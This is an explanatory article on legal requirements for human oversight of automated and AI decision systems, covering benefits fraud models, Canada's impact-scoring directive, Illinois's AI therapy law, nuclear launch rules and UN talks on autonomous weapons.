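# Legal requirements for human control of AI systems, and how well they work

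## What a legal requirement of human control is

A legal requirement of human control is a rule that a person must supervise an AI system, approve what it does, or be able to stop it. Supervision, which many laws call "human oversight", covers watching, checking, correcting and stopping the system. Legislatures, ministries and armed forces have begun to write such rules. The European Union's AI Act contains one for high-risk systems, and diplomats in Geneva have been working on a standard for autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. The rules differ in whom they bind, when the person has to act, and what their drafters want from that person.

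### One payment, three levels of control

An ordinary example is how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks benefit advances for fraud. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills before their first payment, and DWP paid 1.4 million of these in 2024/25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public description of the system from December 2025, describes a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests above a set score go to staff, according to the legal magazine Counsel. An officer must then review the available information and confirm or reject the suspicion by declining or approving the advance. The officer doesn't see a risk score and isn't told that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so a referral alone doesn't prove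 anything about the claimant.

The officer has real control over this one payment, since the model alone cannot refuse anybody. But the officer cannot change the threshold, and cannot see the fraud that the model missed or any pattern in whom it flags. DWP states that people make all payment decisions, but it also compares waiting times for referred requests with those for requests "approved automatically", so this seems to be true only of requests that reach an officer.

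The organisation controls the model. DWP monitors the model's performance, tests for statistical disparities between groups of claimants, and retrains it when performance drops significantly or a disparity appears. An officer's review of individual files, however careful, includes none of these tasks.

Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, *Use of computers*, lets a computer make benefit decisions on the minister's behalf, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. DWP's policy is that an officer decides each referred advance, but this section does not require it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also asked DWP to report every year on how data analytics affect vulnerable claimants and people with protected characteristics. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, called DWP's compliance weak, partly because it had withheld the results of its fairness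 analysis. DWP has since published an assessment for 2024/25.

Human control granted at one level can be undone at another. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers formally had the power to override it, that is, to reject or reverse what the system proposed, but they had little control in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions, reports that advisers had too many cases and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

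New York's legislature put duties at all three levels into a single law. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) defined "meaningful human review" as review by trained people who understand the tool and have authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. It required agencies to assess each tool at least every two years, stop using any that produced discriminatory outcomes, and send each assessment to the governor and legislative leaders thirty days before putting the tool to use. The governor signed the bill in December 2025, as Zach Williams reported for Bloomberg Government. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) then repealed the whole article before it could take effect. The repeal became law on 13 February, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

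Political control includes the power to drop the requirement, as in a similar case a year earlier. A 2024 New York State Senate bill barred agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance without "continued and operational meaningful human review", and the newsletter Byte Back reported the rule's removal in February 2025.

### In, on and over the loop

The levels describe whose authority is at work. A separate vocabulary describes when the person acts, relative to the machine.

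A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot take an action until that person approves it. The benefits officer is in the loop for every referred advance that the department might refuse. A military officer is also in the loop if they must authorise each strike that targeting software proposes.

A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. Examples are the safety driver in a self-driving test car and a sailor who watches a defensive gun fire automatically at incoming missiles and can switch it off.

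People are *over the loop* when they set the system's goals and limits and review its results in aggregate. DWP's managers do this when they check a year of referrals and retrain the model. A commander would do it by setting the area, hours and type of target for a group of armed drones, then reviewing the record of engagements.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe the trade-offs of each arrangement. Having a person approve every action gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it decays into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Having a person watch for exceptions keeps the system fast but relies on attention, which fades. Aggregate review works at any volume, but reviewers find harm to an individual late. They recommend combining the three according to the stakes. They also argue that a person cannot approve each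 action of an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks. That is probably right if it means every single step, but a person can still approve certain classes of action, which they also propose.

A statute that uses the phrase "human in the loop" should define it, because it has more than one meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, and in debates on autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning the person may only be supplying feedback that developers use to train the model, which gives no control over any particular decision. The AI Act avoids the phrase's main ambiguity by specifying what the person must be able to do. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets its Article 14 as requiring that a person be able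 to override the system, but not that a person be present.

### Who is bound, and who can enforce

The same sentence about human control has very different force depending on the kind of document that contains it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that join it | Other member states, mostly by diplomatic means; an international court if the states accept its jurisdiction; national courts where domestic law gives the treaty effect |
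| Statute | The people, firms and public bodies that the legislature names in it | Courts, regulators and prosecutors; sometimes the affected person, by suing |
| Regulation | In most countries, those covered by rules that an agency makes under a statute; in the EU, a regulation is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state | The responsible agency and the courts |
| Executive order | Agencies and officials under the president or head of government | The issuer, who can also revoke it; courts, chiefly where the order exceeds the issuer's powers |
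| Military directive | The defence ministry and the armed forces | Superiors in the chain of command |
| Doctrine | Nobody strictly; it guides how commanders plan and fight | Commanders and instructors, through training and evaluation |

Governments also issue directives for civilian agencies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal institutions to score their systems by impact. Higher scores bring stricter requirements, up to keeping a person in the loop. The directive applies only to federal institutions, so it doesn't cover a private bank that uses the same software.

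An Austrian dispute shows why it matters which kind of instrument gives staff the power to override a system. Austria's public employment service built an algorithm to estimate job seekers' prospects and left the final decision to its advisers. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the country's Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, recounted the objection that the advisers' power to decide rested on internal guidelines, which did not bind the agency and which no outside body could review. The objection ultimately failed. Eurofound (2025), the EU agency for working conditions, reports that a lower court reconsidered the case in September 2025, found the system compatible with EU data protection law and confirmed that advisers kept full authority to decide. The objection is still relevant to drafters, because an agency that grants the right to override in a guideline can generally withdraw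 it by changing the guideline.

### Why lawmakers want a person there

Lawmakers who require human control of an AI system are usually concerned about errors. The system will sometimes be wrong, and a person with other information may notice in time.

A second reason is that someone must be legally responsible for a wrongful arrest or an unlawful strike, and a machine cannot be. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) bases its case for human oversight partly on this responsibility, and says the person involved in a military decision should have domain knowledge, training and support. British public law has an older version of this principle, under which an official who has discretion must actually exercise it.

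Dignity is a different kind of reason for requiring human control, because it does not depend on how often the system makes mistakes. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that no institution should leave decisions about credit, health care, employment or criminal justice entirely to automated systems, and that people should be able to understand and challenge decisions about them. On this view, a claimant turned down by a perfectly accurate machine would still have grounds to complain that no person heard their case.

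Democratic authority also matters, because public power should trace back to people whom voters can remove. That includes the power to decide whether an agency may use a given system at all.

A rule can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Such nominal review, in which a person signs off without examining the case, puts a responsible person's name on file but catches almost no errors.

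Even naming a human reviewer may achieve little. Darapaneni and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a reviewer who takes the blame for a failure they lacked the information or authority to prevent. They argue that such a reviewer's approval leaves the organisation just as accountable, but they concede that no court has yet divided responsibility between an AI agent's principal and its reviewer.

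DWP hides the risk score from the officer, which should help the officer judge the request on its merits and catch errors. But an officer who does not know that the referral came from a model cannot tell the claimant why the payment stopped for a check, and giving people an explanation is a large part of respecting their dignity. Section 2 of the 1998 Act satisfies democratic authority, because Parliament plainly authorised computer decisions, but it allows a claimant to go through the whole process without a person ever considering the claim.

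Critics of these phrases divide the problems in a similar way. *Humanwashing* (2026), which criticizes human oversight as a form of reassurance, cites Eggert's three problems with the popular notion of "meaningful human control": compliance, dignity and responsibility. A drafter who has not decided which purpose matters most will have trouble judging later whether anyone met the requirement.

### Bainbridge's argument

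All of this assumes that the person can do the job. The classic reason to doubt that comes from industrial automation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants where engineers had automated normal operation and kept an operator for emergencies, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

The argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard ones, and they consist of monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

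Taking over requires skill, and skill needs practice that the automation has removed. An operator who once controlled the plant by hand but has since only watched it may now be, in effect, inexperienced. Knowledge of the process also suffers, since people retrieve it easily only if they use it often and acquire it properly only by acting and seeing what happens. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who must step in suddenly has to act on minimal information. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

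Bainbridge thought monitoring was worse, though it looks easier. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person can and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, yet the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called monitoring of this kind "an impossible task". Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

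The speed problem mostly does not apply to a benefits office. An officer can take time over a file and may look at evidence that the model never used, and Bainbridge allowed that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The argument about practice applies almost unchanged. One consequence, which Bainbridge drew for plants, is that the systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of failure. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

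Automation bias and deskilling can both undermine human control. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The AI Act expressly mentions it and requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of it. *Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the worry about AI agents as "oversight degrades the overseer".

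Automation bias and deskilling both damage a supervisor's *analytical capacity*, the ability to reach a sound judgment independently of the machine. Automation bias threatens judgment in the case at hand, which is the officer's ability to form a view of this file, in the time available, that the machine's output has not already fixed. Deskilling threatens skill over time, the ability to still assess such a file after years of working with the machine. An officer can have one without the other. A veteran with forty files to clear before lunch has the skill but no chance to use it. A recruit with a free afternoon may think hard about a file and still miss what is wrong with it because they have never decided one alone.

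General-purpose AI puts more strain on both parts. With a narrow tool, such as a fraud score, the person adds context and weighs the tool's known weaknesses. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that a general-purpose system automates the person's analysis itself. Keeping a human in the loop then becomes incoherent, the paper argues, because the promised savings come only as people stop checking. That goes too far for tasks where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. The argument applies better to summaries of long case files, because an officer has to read the file to find out what the summary left out.

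## Deciding which decisions must stay with people

Anyone drafting a rule on human control has to settle how much of a decision the machine may make. The options run roughly from strict to loose. A request for a Universal Credit advance could fall under any of them:

- The law forbids the machine the decision. An officer decides every request, and no model may grant or refuse one.
- The machine advises and a person decides. DWP handles referred requests this way now.
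- The machine decides, and a person reviews the decision on request. The model refuses the advance and the claimant can ask an officer to look again. EU data protection law gives people a right of this kind against some automated decisions.
- The machine acts under a supervisor who can stop it. Refusals go out automatically while an officer watches and can halt them.
- A public body approves the system before deployment, and after that nobody has to look at individual decisions.

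The order is only rough. Review on request depends on claimants to find errors, and many will not know they have grounds to complain. A supervisor overseeing all the decisions might notice a fault that affects thousands of people, but will probably miss one that affects a single claimant. A statute can also combine options, for example by requiring both approval before deployment and a human decision in each case, or by letting the machine approve claims but not refuse them.

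### Nuclear launch

Governments have been most willing to bar machines from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

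The commitment is one sentence in a meeting summary. It creates no legal duty and provides for no inspections. It also doesn't define control, so a president who had a few minutes to decide and approved whatever a machine recommended could claim to have complied.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties had sought the same ban in 2023. A statute would bind the Pentagon and would be harder for a later president to withdraw than a statement made at a summit.

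The draft would allow AI-assisted nuclear targeting because it covers only the decision to launch or detonate. Before that decision, sensors report a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, and planners match weapons to targets and prepare options for the president to choose from. Software could do much of this earlier work, provided that a person made the final choice. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting in a separate bill on 2 June. The committee largely followed a different bill, which Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June, and the draft contains no such ban.

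This gap is serious because a president who chooses among three options compiled by a model still decides whether to launch, but has no control over which options are listed and almost no time to ask what was left out. There is a case for the narrower wording, since military planning already depends on computers, and a ban on any AI in targeting would need a workable way to distinguish AI from ordinary software. The draft's general requirements for supervision and a means to stop the system might also apply to targeting software, but they would not reserve the choice of targets for people.

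The launch ban is easier to defend than almost any other rule that reserves a decision for people. A launch is irreversible and could hardly do more harm. Nobody can show that a machine would decide better, because there are too few past launch decisions to test it on.

### Canada's scoring system

Most decisions are less serious and far more common, and a legislature can't list them all. One alternative is to grade them by risk. The EU's AI Act does this with broad categories, and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a questionnaire.

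Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support decisions affecting a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if an officer makes the final decision. It applies to simple rule-based software as well as AI, provided the software assists or replaces human judgement. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts about 97 federal institutions as subject to it. The directive does not cover the tax agency, the armed forces or national security systems.

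The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire, known as the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the current scoring. Answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages the risk. A department that earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its raw score. The resulting percentage of the maximum score determines the level.

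| Level | Score | Impact | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to none | The system | No approval required |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | The system | No approval required |
| III | 51–75% | High | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

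A human must therefore make the final decision from Level III upwards. At those levels, the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires human intervention at specific points during the decision-making process. The government amended the directive in June 2025. The consultation draft for that amendment, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept Level III as the threshold for a human final decision. It added that people should be able to override the system at every level, and that departments should record overrides and use the record to find faults.

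Two features of the scoring can reduce human control. The first is the deduction for mitigation, which can move a project to a lower level. A system with a raw score of 95 is at 56%, which is Level III, but good mitigation lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48%, and the department no longer has to have a person decide. That might be sensible if the mitigation makes errors rarer, but consultations also earn mitigation points, and it is much less clear that they have this effect. The second is that the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so a department that has not studied its system's effects can end up at a lower level than one that has.

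Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) built a tool for work permit applications from people who are already in the country. The tool sorts applications by complexity and can find a routine applicant eligible by itself, but it cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision.

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which used an older version of the questionnaire, gave the tool a raw score of 52. Its 35 mitigation points did not qualify it for the deduction, so the score stayed at 52, which put the tool at Level II. IRCC's answers that the stakes of the decisions were very high and that the system's assessments required judgement or discretion added 4 points each. Questions about the severity, duration and reversibility of the effects added only 8 points in total, while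 questions about data, such as its security classification and the number of sources, added 22.

So the directive would have let this system decide without direct human involvement, although its own department considered the stakes very high. Officers make the final decisions because IRCC designed the process that way. IRCC rated the effects as small because the tool can only approve. That reasoning is fair for the people the tool approves, but it does little to show that the effects are small for everyone else, who must wait for an officer.

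The score also doesn't reflect how much the machine decides. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) assessed an AI assistant that advises staff on old pay cases and decides nothing itself. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gives the assistant a raw score of 54, slightly higher than the work permit tool's, and a final score of 46 after the mitigation deduction. The current questionnaire still gives data the most weight, with up to 55 points, compared with 52 for impact. It no longer asks whether the stakes are very high. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), it does ask about harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, which is probably the better question.

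By December 2023 IRCC had published seven assessments, including those of tools for refugee sponsorship and visitor visas. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, lists all seven at Level II. The directive may have encouraged cautious designs that deserved a moderate rating, or the threshold may be too high to catch the decisions people worry about. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so a drafter who copies the Canadian model should run some familiar high-stakes systems through the questionnaire before setting the threshold.

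### Illinois and AI therapy

A legislature can also reserve decisions in a single field without scoring. Illinois did this for psychotherapy in August 2025 with the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

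The act also limits what professionals may hand over to AI, and here it mixes several of the options:

- AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. Approval by the therapist does not lift these bans.
- AI may draft recommendations and treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them.
- AI may handle scheduling, billing and records, with the therapist fully responsible for the results. If it records or transcribes a session for this purpose, the client must first consent in writing.

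A ban like this is easier to apply than a score, because a therapist can read the list and know what is forbidden. The difficulty lies in the definitions. The act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and it defines therapeutic communication as happening in a clinical or professional setting. A person who describes their depression to a general-purpose chatbot at home may well fall outside the act, although the conversation could look much like one the act forbids in a clinic. The definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians, so the limits on professionals' use of AI do not appear to apply to psychiatrists.

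The list is also a little odd in what it treats as dangerous. A therapist can approve a treatment plan drafted entirely by software, but cannot let software flag that a client sounds distressed, even as a prompt for the therapist's own judgement. The legislature may have distrusted emotion recognition as a technology. If so, the case for that ban rests on accuracy and could weaken as the technology improves. The ban on AI conversations could have a more lasting basis in the view that people in therapy are owed a human to talk to.

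### Criteria for choosing

The most common reason for reserving a decision for people is that its outcome could be severe. The EDPS (2026) advises more formal and robust oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches where the risk is lower. This is sound advice on how much effort to put into oversight, but it does not settle who should decide, because a severe outcome makes a person's mistakes as harmful as a machine's.

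Reversibility is a clearer guide. Review on request works only if the reviewer can still undo the harm, so it suits a refused permit much better than a drone strike. Drafters should also ask whether people will in fact get the decision reversed. IRCC classed the effects of its work permit decisions as reversible partly because a refused applicant has 90 days to reapply and can go to the Federal Court. But these options may not undo the harm for an applicant who loses a job in the meantime or cannot afford a lawyer.

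The need for speed usually limits how people can control a system. Nobody can approve each shot of a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, so a rule requiring approval would in effect ban the gun's automatic mode. If that is unacceptable, people can only be on or over the loop. But sometimes the delay a person adds is a reason to keep them in the loop. A few minutes of hesitation before a nuclear launch could give someone time to discover that the attack warning was false.

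The need for discretion is a reason to leave a decision to a person when the rules cannot anticipate every case. The Canadian directive leaves out software that merely applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. This seems right, because having an officer work out the applicant's age would add only a chance of error. Deciding whether an applicant had a good excuse for missing a deadline does require discretion, because applicants may offer excuses that the rules did not foresee. But officials with discretion also treat similar people differently, so the need for discretion is not enough on its own to show that a person should decide.

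The remaining criterion is whether people, machines or a combination of the two make fewer mistakes. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) argued that the AI Act, then a proposal, should rely on human oversight only where tests show that it prevents harm. The simplest test compares outcomes under human oversight with those the machine would have produced alone. Walter proposed that the law limit or prohibit oversight that makes outcomes worse.

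Such a test has to count both kinds of mistake that Walter describes, failing to correct wrong advice and "correcting" right advice. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. Its supervisors detect and correct half of these errors (a catch rate of 50%), so 100 remain. But they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 196 new errors and brings the total to 296.

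Now give the same supervisors a machine that is wrong 10% of the time. They correct 500 of its 1,000 errors and spoil 180 of its 9,000 correct decisions, and the total falls to 680. In general, review reduces errors only when

*m × k > (1 − m) × f*

where *m* is the machine's error rate, *k* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of correct decisions that supervisors wrongly overturn. As *m* falls, supervisors who once helped can start to do harm without getting any worse at their job. A rule that reserves a decision on grounds of accuracy should therefore carry a date for testing it again.

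### When the machine is more accurate

The case against reserving decisions for people is that doing so can lead to more errors. If the 10,000 decisions were about which emergency patients to treat first, some of the 96 extra errors would kill people, and it would be little comfort to their families that a person had made the final decision.

Leaving decisions to people can also make them less fair. Walter cites research by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that if American judges had followed the recommendations of algorithmic risk assessments, incarceration rates would have been considerably lower with no loss of public safety. Human Rights Watch had earlier found that judges commonly overruled such recommendations in ways that hurt defendants. If these findings hold, letting judges override the recommendations sent more people to jail without making the public safer.

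Walter also cites contrary evidence from a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which decision-makers in a real service overruled many of an algorithm's erroneous recommendations. Walter therefore wants to test each use rather than abandon oversight altogether. Such tests are hard to run when the decision prevents anyone from observing the relevant outcome, as when a court jails a defendant and never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

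Defenders of human decisions reply that people are owed more than accuracy. A defendant can offer a judge an argument that no one has made before and expect reasons that respond to it. Somebody also has to answer for the decision if it is wrong. This reply is strongest where people disagree about what a correct decision would be. An algorithm can estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, but how large a chance justifies jail is a political question that a more accurate estimate does not settle. The reply is much weaker for deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, because most patients would want the more accurate reader and can hold the hospital responsible for choosing it.

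Accountability does not always require a person to decide each case. Parliament can set the acceptable level of risk, a named official can answer for the system, and anyone the system refuses can receive reasons and an appeal. These measures would answer much of the argument from legitimacy while keeping the machine's accuracy. They would not satisfy people who think no machine should send a person to jail, whatever its error rate. A legislature may reasonably take that view, but it should then find out how much harm the choice does and who loses their life or liberty because of it.

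Reserving a decision for people sometimes gives up less than it seems to, because a drafter can reserve only one side of the decision. Canada's work permit tool is allowed to find people eligible but never to turn them down. A bail law could similarly let a recommendation to release take effect automatically but allow only a judge to order detention. Based on Stevenson and Doleac's findings, such a rule might capture much of the gain from automation, and no one would go to jail on a machine's recommendation alone. Automating approvals suits decisions where a mistaken approval does little damage. For a gun licence, the drafter would want to reserve the approval for a person instead.

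## Agreeing an international standard for autonomous weapons

Diplomats have spent more than a decade trying to write a rule for autonomous weapons that would reserve certain decisions for people. A legislature could pass such a rule by outvoting the members who disagree, but in the diplomats' forum a single government can block it.

### The Convention and its expert group

Countries discuss a standard for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that many others support, as the Turkish news site Anews explains. A country can also hold up a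 meeting. In November 2023 Russia blocked the rules of procedure for the annual session, which took up more than a day and kept observers out of the substantive discussions, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups.

Members agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and in 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By the 2021 Review Conference, which is held every five years, most members wanted curbs. The United States and Russia opposed them, and the conference produced only a vague statement, The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reports.

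In 2023 members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this a carefully crafted formula in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. An "instrument" could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same text. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and kept revising his draft, known as the rolling text.

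### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons. "Meaningful" is meant to exclude nominal control, such as a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but a commander can't tell from the word how much control is enough. In 2025 the United States made the more basic objection that "human control" was a new term that existing law did not require, according to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025).

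The rolling text used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. This wording allows the amount of control to vary. For example, a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea may need less supervision than a drone that searches a town. The drawback is that the military that wants to use the weapon will usually decide how much control each context requires. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025.

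At the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the Chair reversed the order to "control and human judgement". Transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show why several governments wanted the change. Israel argued that the old phrase could lead people to assume that a human must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain said that armed forces control weapons in many ways, and that human mechanisms are only one of them. Portugal worried that control might stop being inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

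One proposed addition would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, in effect keeping a person on the loop from launch to impact. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has pressed for a treaty for years, did not insist on constant control either. Its representative said that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. If that is right, a commander exercises most of the control by setting limits before launch, and the wording of those limits matters more than the name of the standard.

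Some still defend the word "meaningful." Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says meaningful human control is urgently needed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the same session on the retreat from the term.

### What the December 2025 draft required

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), is the fullest version of the standard to start from. Its provisions vary a good deal in force.

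| Provision | Force in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war | Prohibited |
| Using them if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires | Prohibited |
| Using them to attack civilians or civilian objects | Prohibited |
| Not making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures | "Shall" |
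| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | "Needed" |
| Individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of command | "Must" |
| Internal procedures to investigate and report possible violations | "Must" |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | "Should" |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | "Should" |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | "Should" |
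| Legal reviews, testing, training and steps against automation bias | "Should" |

The draft therefore uses "should" for nearly all the measures that would make human control concrete. Another paragraph says that states "must" take the measures into account when they design, develop and use these weapons, but a state can do that and still decide against a measure.

In the final session, delegates disagreed about whether every autonomous weapon needs all of the measures. The ICRC argued that it does, even if the details vary from case to case. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, because the right ones depend on the circumstances. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" made essential safeguards optional. Canada is probably right that a minefield-clearing robot and a swarm of armed drones need different controls, but that is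 a reason to keep the details flexible, not to let a state omit a time limit altogether.

### One loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it. Suppose an army has loitering munitions whose software recognises three types of enemy armoured vehicle. A commander sends ten of these drones into a six-by-four-kilometre area where scouts have seen tanks, and allows each to search for forty minutes. A village lies at one edge of the area. The enemy jams radio signals, so nobody can contact the drones after launch.

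These drones clearly fall under the draft's definition, because they identify, select and engage vehicles without an operator. The commander has told them what kind of vehicle to look for, but under the December draft, a weapon is still autonomous if a person only sets the target's parameters.

In September 2026 the group added an exemption for attacks in which the people responsible have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the Chair put on record that the phrase means a group the personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the system selects does not qualify. Another United Nations transcript shows that Norway had given the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road. So if the commander sent the same ten drones against that convoy,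 they would apparently fall outside the standard, although the law of war would still apply to the attack.

Norway, Britain and others wanted the exemption to apply only if the commander had also considered or determined the circumstances of the attack. Those circumstances matter with this munition because the convoy may have driven into the village by the time the drones arrive. China opposed making the moment of engagement a condition. It pointed out that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War without knowing when they would go off, and feared that the definition would cover many weapons that nobody considers autonomous.

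If the drones do fall under the standard, the prohibitions apply first. If tests show that the software often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, the commander cannot anticipate and limit the drones' effects near a farming village and must not launch them there. But the draft does not set an acceptable error rate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) notes that lawyers also disagree about whether, under existing law, a whole class of targets can count as the "specific military objective" at which an attack must be directed. If it cannot, an order to attack "any tank of these three types in the box" might itself be unlawful.

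A human in the chain of command has to assess whether an attack meets the legal obligations, which include distinguishing soldiers from civilians, taking precautions, and not causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. The commander must do this before launch, for vehicles nobody has yet seen. A tank in an empty field and a tank parked beside a school require different legal judgments, but the drones do not check for this difference.

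This is why the limits on the operation matter. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The commander has limited the operation to three vehicle types, forty minutes, 24 square kilometres and ten strikes. But 600 square kilometres and twelve hours would also be limits, and the ICRC acknowledged that the measures prescribe no maximum area or time. A smaller area and a shorter flight make it more likely that what the scouts saw is still true when a drone strikes, and the commander has to weigh this against the chance of finding no tanks at all.

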